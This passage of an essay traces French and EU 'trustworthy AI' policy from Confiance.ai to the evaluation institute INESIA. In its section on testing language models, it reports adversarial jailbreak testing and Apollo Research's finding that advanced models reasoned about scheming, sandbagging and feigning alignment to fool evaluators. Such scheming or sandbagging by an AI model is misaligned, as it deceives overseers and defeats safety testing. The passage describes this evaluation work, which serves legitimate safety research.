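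The bank may not notice the gap between the districts, because its own losses depend mainly on borrowers who fail to repay. It could call the model "business-critical" and test it thoroughly on that basis. The ministry's list of nine industries that needed IA de confiance included banking and insurance, but as buyers of the technology. The HLEG's requirements also cover the applicant. Under them, someone has to look for the gap, explain the refusal in terms she can understand, and give her a way to contest it. From December 2027, the AI Act makes part of this law. The bank must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses the model, and the applicant can demand an explanation of the model's role in the decision.

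Nearly all of this is irrelevant to Renault's weld inspector, because a weld has no rights and cannot suffer discrimination. Accuracy and a fallback plan still matter. The HLEG guidelines call for both but do not specify how an engineer should set or verify them, whereas Confiance.ai's method produces a stated range of brightness and a cost for each kind of error. The inspector probably also falls outside the Act's high-risk duties, since it checks product quality and performs no safety function in the machine around it. The UK government's *Regulation EU 2026/1744 EM*, a memorandum on the 2026 changes, mentions calls to clarify that general automation features are out of scope.

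The EU's list raises the question of how the weld-inspection software affects its operator, which accuracy tests do not settle. If she sees only the images the software marks "unknown", she may lose the practice she needs to judge them, and her oversight becomes a formality.

A bank could use Confiance.ai's method to assess a model's fairness. It would add fairness as an attribute, require that refusal rates for reliable borrowers differ by no more than two percentage points between districts, and test the model against that limit. The two ideas differ in who decides whether to include fairness. The HLEG considered all seven of its requirements equally important, although it accepted that context affects how they apply. In Confiance.ai's method, the engineers and their clients choose the attributes for each use, and a bank has little commercial reason to choose fairness.

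### A trusted supplier

The Conseil d'État's inclusion of strategic autonomy is related to another French use of "de confiance", which concerns the supplier's nationality. In May 2021 the government launched a "cloud de confiance" label for online computing services. The label relied on a security qualification from the national cybersecurity agency and was partly meant to protect data from foreign laws such as the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. The government accepted American software if a European company ran the service, and Thales set up such a company with Google.

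The same meaning appears in the *Pacte Numérique et IA*, which two ministers signed on 10 September 2026 with an industry committee for "Logiciels et Solutions Numériques de Confiance". According to numerique.gouv.fr, a firm can join if it has its head office and industrial capacity in France, does not depend on extraterritorial rules, and agrees with the aim of digital sovereignty. A French firm could meet these conditions even if its software were badly tested. The HLEG did not ask where a supplier was based, so a German firm with an excellent weld-inspection system might satisfy all of its requirements and still be unable to join the pact.

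Concern about sovereignty is reasonable, because a foreign government may force a supplier to hand over data or cut off a service, and no test of the model would reveal that risk. But this risk is different from a missed defect, and there is little evidence that it has changed the meaning of IA de confiance. In the pact, "de confiance" appears in the name of the committee, while the ministers spoke mostly of sovereignty. Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the company's products as "sustainable, sovereign, and trustworthy", treating sovereignty and trustworthiness as separate qualities. IRT SystemX comes closer to merging them when it presents the association that followed Confiance.ai as part of a strategy for European autonomy.

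### Ethics washing and acceptable risk

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and HLEG member, attacked the guidelines as soon as they came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He said the group, which was dominated by industry, had softened them into mere concerns. He suspected companies of organising ethical debates to delay binding law. He also thought "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. Still, he considered the guidelines the best of their kind anywhere.

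The EU has since addressed part of the criticism by passing a binding law, whose ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025. But the law does not apply to military AI, so it still lacks the red line on weapons that Metzinger proposed.

His accusation of ethics washing fits Confiance.ai poorly, since the programme offered engineering methods and did not present them as a substitute for regulation. It fits the ministers of 2021 somewhat better, because they promised fair and ethical results in a chapter whose spending went to safety, certification and industrial platforms. His point about language also has limited force against the engineers, who defined trustworthiness as a verifiable ability to meet expectations and could have written "dependability" instead with little loss. The missing red lines are a more serious problem for the French term. Thales and Naval Group make weapons,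 and an assurance case can show that a weapon works as specified without addressing whether anyone should build it.

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford, argues that the Act treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. But experts and officials set the threshold for acceptable risk, whereas people trust in degrees and for many reasons. A claimant may distrust a compliant benefits system because the same office once treated her badly, or trust a poor one because the office's staff are kind. After reviewing research on AI in public services, the three concluded that the EU's chances of producing trust through regulation were uncertain. The European Commission's claim that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer" is open to this criticism.

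A regulator needs some threshold and can't realistically wait for each citizen to decide. Confiance.ai's engineers also avoided the confusion by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness, but their definition leaves open whose expectations count. Renault decides how heavily to penalise a missed defect, while the people who will ride in the car bear much of the risk and have to rely on vehicle safety law.

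The criticism applies more fully to the French ministers, who expected testing and certification to lead to adoption. This is plausible for industrial buyers, since a quality manager at Renault can read the test results and change her mind. But a loan applicant will never see an assurance case, and has little reason to trust a bank's software just because an engineer was satisfied with it.

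## The successor association and the evaluation institute INESIA, 2024 to 2026

When Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, its partners had a method and a catalogue of software, but no budget to maintain them. They had also left out generative AI, which most people by then meant when they said AI. The partners planned an international successor organisation to look after the catalogue, and the state grouped four of its own bodies into a new institute, INESIA, to evaluate the most advanced models.

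### A European home for the tools

In November 2024 the state launched 35 "Convergence IA" challenges, ahead of the AI summit that Paris hosted the following February. It had chosen them from more than 100 applications, all received within four working days. One challenge was a project to take Confiance.ai abroad. *Découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (France 2030, 2025), a press release of 10 February, announced the project's main result, an open-source "European Trustworthy AI Foundation". Its annex describes the foundation as still "en cours de construction" (under construction).

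Confiance.ai's successor was an association, the European Trustworthy AI Association. In French law, donors to a foundation give up money or property permanently, whereas an association needs only members and a purpose. An association is therefore easier to start, but it depends on its members' continued contributions. Those contributions matter because software like NeuralDE, the library that cleans up Air Liquide's night-time images, needs regular maintenance as the programs around it change. Publishing it as open source lets outsiders inspect it, which is useful for anything that supports a safety argument, but brings in no income. The prize money for all 35 challenges, which France 2030 put at more than 1 million euros, could not replace Confiance.ai's 45 million.

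The release names eight partners. Four are in the EU: the German AI research centre DFKI, the German engineering association VDE, a computing institute at the National Technical University of Athens, and the French group Positive.ai. The other four are the Simula laboratory in Norway, Responsible AI UK, a computing research centre in Montreal, and the Ethical AI Governance Group in the United States. The September 2026 pact on French digital suppliers requires a French head office, which would exclude seven of the eight.

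The "European" label did not exclude outsiders, and the partners wanted to promote their method as a world standard. This is compatible with IRT SystemX's talk of European autonomy. If certifiers elsewhere adopted the method, companies already using it would have an advantage, and Europe would depend less on standards written by others.

By 2025 officials were using the label "IA de confiance" very loosely. France 2030 counted 15 of the 35 challenges as helping to deploy "une IA durable et de confiance" (sustainable and trusted AI), apparently the 15 that the annex lists under the fundamentals of AI, since the numbers match. That list includes Confiance.ai, but also a firefighting robot and a platform for designing enzymes that make rare sugars.

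### Testing a model that will answer anything

Two others among the 15 dealt with a problem Confiance.ai had not studied. Renault's weld inspector works only within a stated domain, but users can ask a general-purpose language model about anything, in any wording, and some of them want it to do harm.

PRISM Eval tested how well 25 language models resist malicious instructions. Its method, "dynamic adversarial optimisation", is roughly a program that keeps adjusting its attack until it gets past the model's refusals. Confiance.ai's definition of robustness concerns only small alterations, so it does not cover an attacker who can rewrite a request completely. PRISM Eval therefore measured resilience by how long an attack took to succeed. In an invented example, a model broken after two minutes and one broken after ten hours have both failed, but the second takes much more effort to attack.

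Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. It gave models a goal and placed them in settings that encouraged scheming. It tested for behaviours such as underperforming on purpose and pretending to share the developer's aims. Some of the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's o1 in particular, reasoned about how to scheme.

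Villani had worried that a company might show inspectors a different version of its software. A model that can recognise a test and hold back is also a problem for any testing institute, because it could mislead inspectors without the company's knowledge. AIMOS, the CEA's tool for altering test images, has no defence against this and did not need one for its work on welds.

### Four state bodies under one name

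In April 2023, the Institut Montaigne had described systems like ChatGPT as a "changement de paradigme" after years of specialised AI. In its later note, it treated the evaluation centre as only the first step towards a full authority, which would also help AI companies manage their risks. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the Institut Montaigne concluded that France was now behind.

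France joined the international network of AI safety institutes before it inaugurated its own, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. In December 2024 the government's AI coordinator, Guillaume Avrin, reviewed the national strategy in *After ChatGPT* (ActuIA, 2024) and wrote that France was the only EU member state to be in the network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute".

The institute's full name is Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. Two parts of the administration lead it. The Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN) coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister. The Direction générale des entreprises (DGE) is the economy ministry's directorate for business and industry. Under them are four members:

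- **ANSSI** is the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the SGDSN. It protects state networks and assesses the security of products.
- **Inria** is the national computer science institute and a founder of Confiance.ai.
- **LNE** is the national metrology and testing laboratory, which joined Confiance.ai in its first year. In a statement of 10 February 2025, LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics over more than 15 years.
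- **PEReN** is a state team of data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms. It is attached to the DGE for its administration.

According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the government grouped four organisations in INESIA without creating a new legal structure. INESIA therefore has no legal personality and cannot hire staff, sign contracts or impose fines in its own name. It is closer to a standing agreement between the four than to the authority that the Institut Montaigne wanted. The arrangement allowed a quick start because LNE already had test benches and ANSSI already had security experts.

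*Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), the government's strategy dossier of 6 February, lists INESIA's official tasks as analysing systemic risks in national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating the performance and dependability of AI models. The dossier also calls INESIA the first institute of its kind in Europe, which is true only of the EU, because the British institute was more than a year older and appears in the dossier's list of network members.

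### How INESIA differs from Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai and INESIA differ most in who does the testing. The companies in Confiance.ai examined systems that they meant to build or use themselves. INESIA has no companies among its members, which brings it closer to Villani's auditors, but none of its three tasks includes the auditors' right to inspect algorithms. Its client is the state, so the job applicant rejected by software could benefit only indirectly, through a regulator that INESIA had helped.

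The two overlap more in what they examine. The government did not restrict the term "modèles d'IA", and LNE still tests robots and image recognition. The attention to "advanced models" is new, and LNE includes it in its own summary of the tasks. The members also brought over some of the older vocabulary. The third task is to evaluate *sûreté de fonctionnement*, a French engineering term for dependability, and Confiance.ai's engineers had described their aim in the same way.

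The dangers differ more clearly. In Confiance.ai's cases, the usual danger was an accident or a costly mistake that no one intended. National security adds people who intend harm, such as someone who uses a language model to plan a cyberattack. An assurance case can cover attackers too, but the risk they pose is harder to estimate than how often a lamp on the production line fails, because attackers look for weaknesses that engineers missed.

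A bad result also has different consequences. If the weld software fails its tests, Renault can resolve the problem by not installing it. If INESIA found that a widely used chatbot gives workable instructions for disabling a water plant, it could warn the government and the developer and pass its evidence to regulators. But under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. INESIA's influence depends on whether the Commission and the developers take its tests seriously, so the quality of its methods matters even more than it would for a body with legal powers.

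### The work up to December 2026

INESIA's four members released their first joint text within a week of the launch, though it was not an INESIA publication. On 7 February 2025 ANSSI presented an analysis of the cyber risks of AI. Inria, LNE and PEReN also signed it, as did the data protection authority CNIL, the armed forces' AI agency and, by ANSSI's count, 19 international partners. The analysis describes how AI systems are exposed to attack and recommends ways to build and integrate them more safely.

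In September 2026 Inria launched the research programme "Évaluation de l'IA" with 13.5 million euros from France 2030. The programme aims to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Inria runs it as the state's programme agency for digital research, a role that involves steering national work in the field. INESIA has no legal personality, so it could not easily have held the money itself. The sum is less than a third of Confiance.ai's budget, which did not have to cover language models.

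The institute released a first batch of its work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article calls it only the national monitoring institute, but shows a photograph of Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, so it almost certainly means INESIA. According to the article, France is far behind the United States and China in making models and hopes to gain some influence through security expertise. This is a more modest ambition than in 2018, when certification was supposed to help French companies sell their own AI systems.

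### Means and independence

Demand for evaluation has grown faster than the state's capacity to provide it. La Lettre's *L’Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (August 2026) reported that ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products containing AI and had issued a call for tenders for a second opinion on how it planned to carry out future evaluations. Asking for an outside check is good practice, but it also suggests that one of INESIA's four members had not yet settled its method a year and a half after the institute's launch.

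Independence is a harder problem, because INESIA's supervisors have other interests in the companies it may need to test. The DGE's job is to help French business. The Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle presented INESIA in a dossier that also celebrated the Paris company Mistral AI as a national success. The same dossier listed a Mistral project among those France 2030 supports and reported partnerships between Mistral and the armed forces ministry, the employment service and the CEA. If INESIA found a serious flaw in a Mistral model, the state would be evaluating a company that it also funds and buys from.

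The state's interest as a customer has since grown. In June 2026 the minister David Amiel began giving AI tools to all state employees. According to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), the state bans employees from using systems such as ChatGPT and imposes a French model to protect sensitive data. This avoids exposing data to a foreign supplier, but it makes an independent test of the French model more important, since civil servants can't switch to a competitor if it performs badly.

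LNE also has a smaller conflict of interest. It promotes its services to companies preparing for the AI Act, so it may have to evaluate a model made by one of its clients. Testing laboratories in other industries have the same problem and usually manage it by separating the teams and publishing their methods.

The economy ministry justified the arrangement by arguing that support for innovation must "go hand in hand with anticipation of the possible risks" (Campus France's English version), and that secure AI would be easier to use in medicine, education and industry. This explains why the DGE has a seat, but not what happens when a test result would hurt a French company. The SGDSN's role may help, since it has no industrial policy to defend, though a security secretariat has its own reasons for keeping results secret. Requiring INESIA to publish its findings on French and foreign models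 alike would answer much of the criticism.

### Confiance, sécurité and souveraineté

INESIA's name uses the word *sécurité* rather than *confiance*. *Sécurité* can mean safety, as in *sécurité routière* (road safety), or security, as in *sécurité informatique* (computer security), and English versions of the name vary. LNE writes "AI Evaluation and Security", while Campus France uses "evaluation and safety" and "assessing and securing" in different paragraphs. The French name therefore does not specify whether the institute is mainly concerned with accidents or attacks, just as *de confiance* did not specify who should do the trusting.

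In early 2025, though, officials still explained the institute in terms of trust. The government's dossier puts INESIA under the heading "Se donner les moyens de bâtir l'IA de confiance" (giving ourselves the means to build AI one can trust), one of four priorities for the next phase of the strategy. In his foreword, Prime Minister François Bayrou acknowledged the public's fears and "réticences légitimes" (legitimate reservations), and presented INESIA as a way to "créer la confiance" (create trust). At the launch, the minister Clara Chappaz said it would help "to understand intelligence models to build trust", according to InDiplomacy. Even ANSSI, a security agency, called its February analysis *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025).

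Bayrou, Chappaz and ANSSI were all talking about whether the public trusts AI, whereas the ministers of 2021 had defined IA de confiance as a set of technologies for auditing and certifying algorithms. In the texts of 2025, officials hope that work on evaluation and security will lead to trust. None of these texts offers evidence that an evaluation institute changes what the public thinks.

The older sense survived in research. In June 2026, the programme for the annual meeting of PEPR IA, a France 2030 research programme, still listed "Trustworthy AI" among its themes, next to frugal and embedded AI. But the state launched PEPR IA in March 2024, so its headings may date from then. The dossier of February 2025 also uses the term in the supplier's sense. Its section on the education and research ministry promises researchers "solutions d'IA de confiance", starting with fields where sovereignty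 or data protection is at stake.

By the second half of 2026, news about the president's own AI activity usually focused on security. Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, took this as a sign that AI now ranked with nuclear weapons and space. She added that companies were still waiting for their new security obligations because the National Assembly had not debated the cybersecurity bill, nearly two years after the EU's deadline. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron was due to receive researchers and industrialists at the Élysée on 9 November for a meeting on "la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle".

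These descriptions come from journalists, and a defence council would deal with security whichever terms were in fashion. Inria's choice of title is better evidence of a change. Five years after helping to found a programme with *confiance* in its name, it called its new programme "Évaluation de l'IA".
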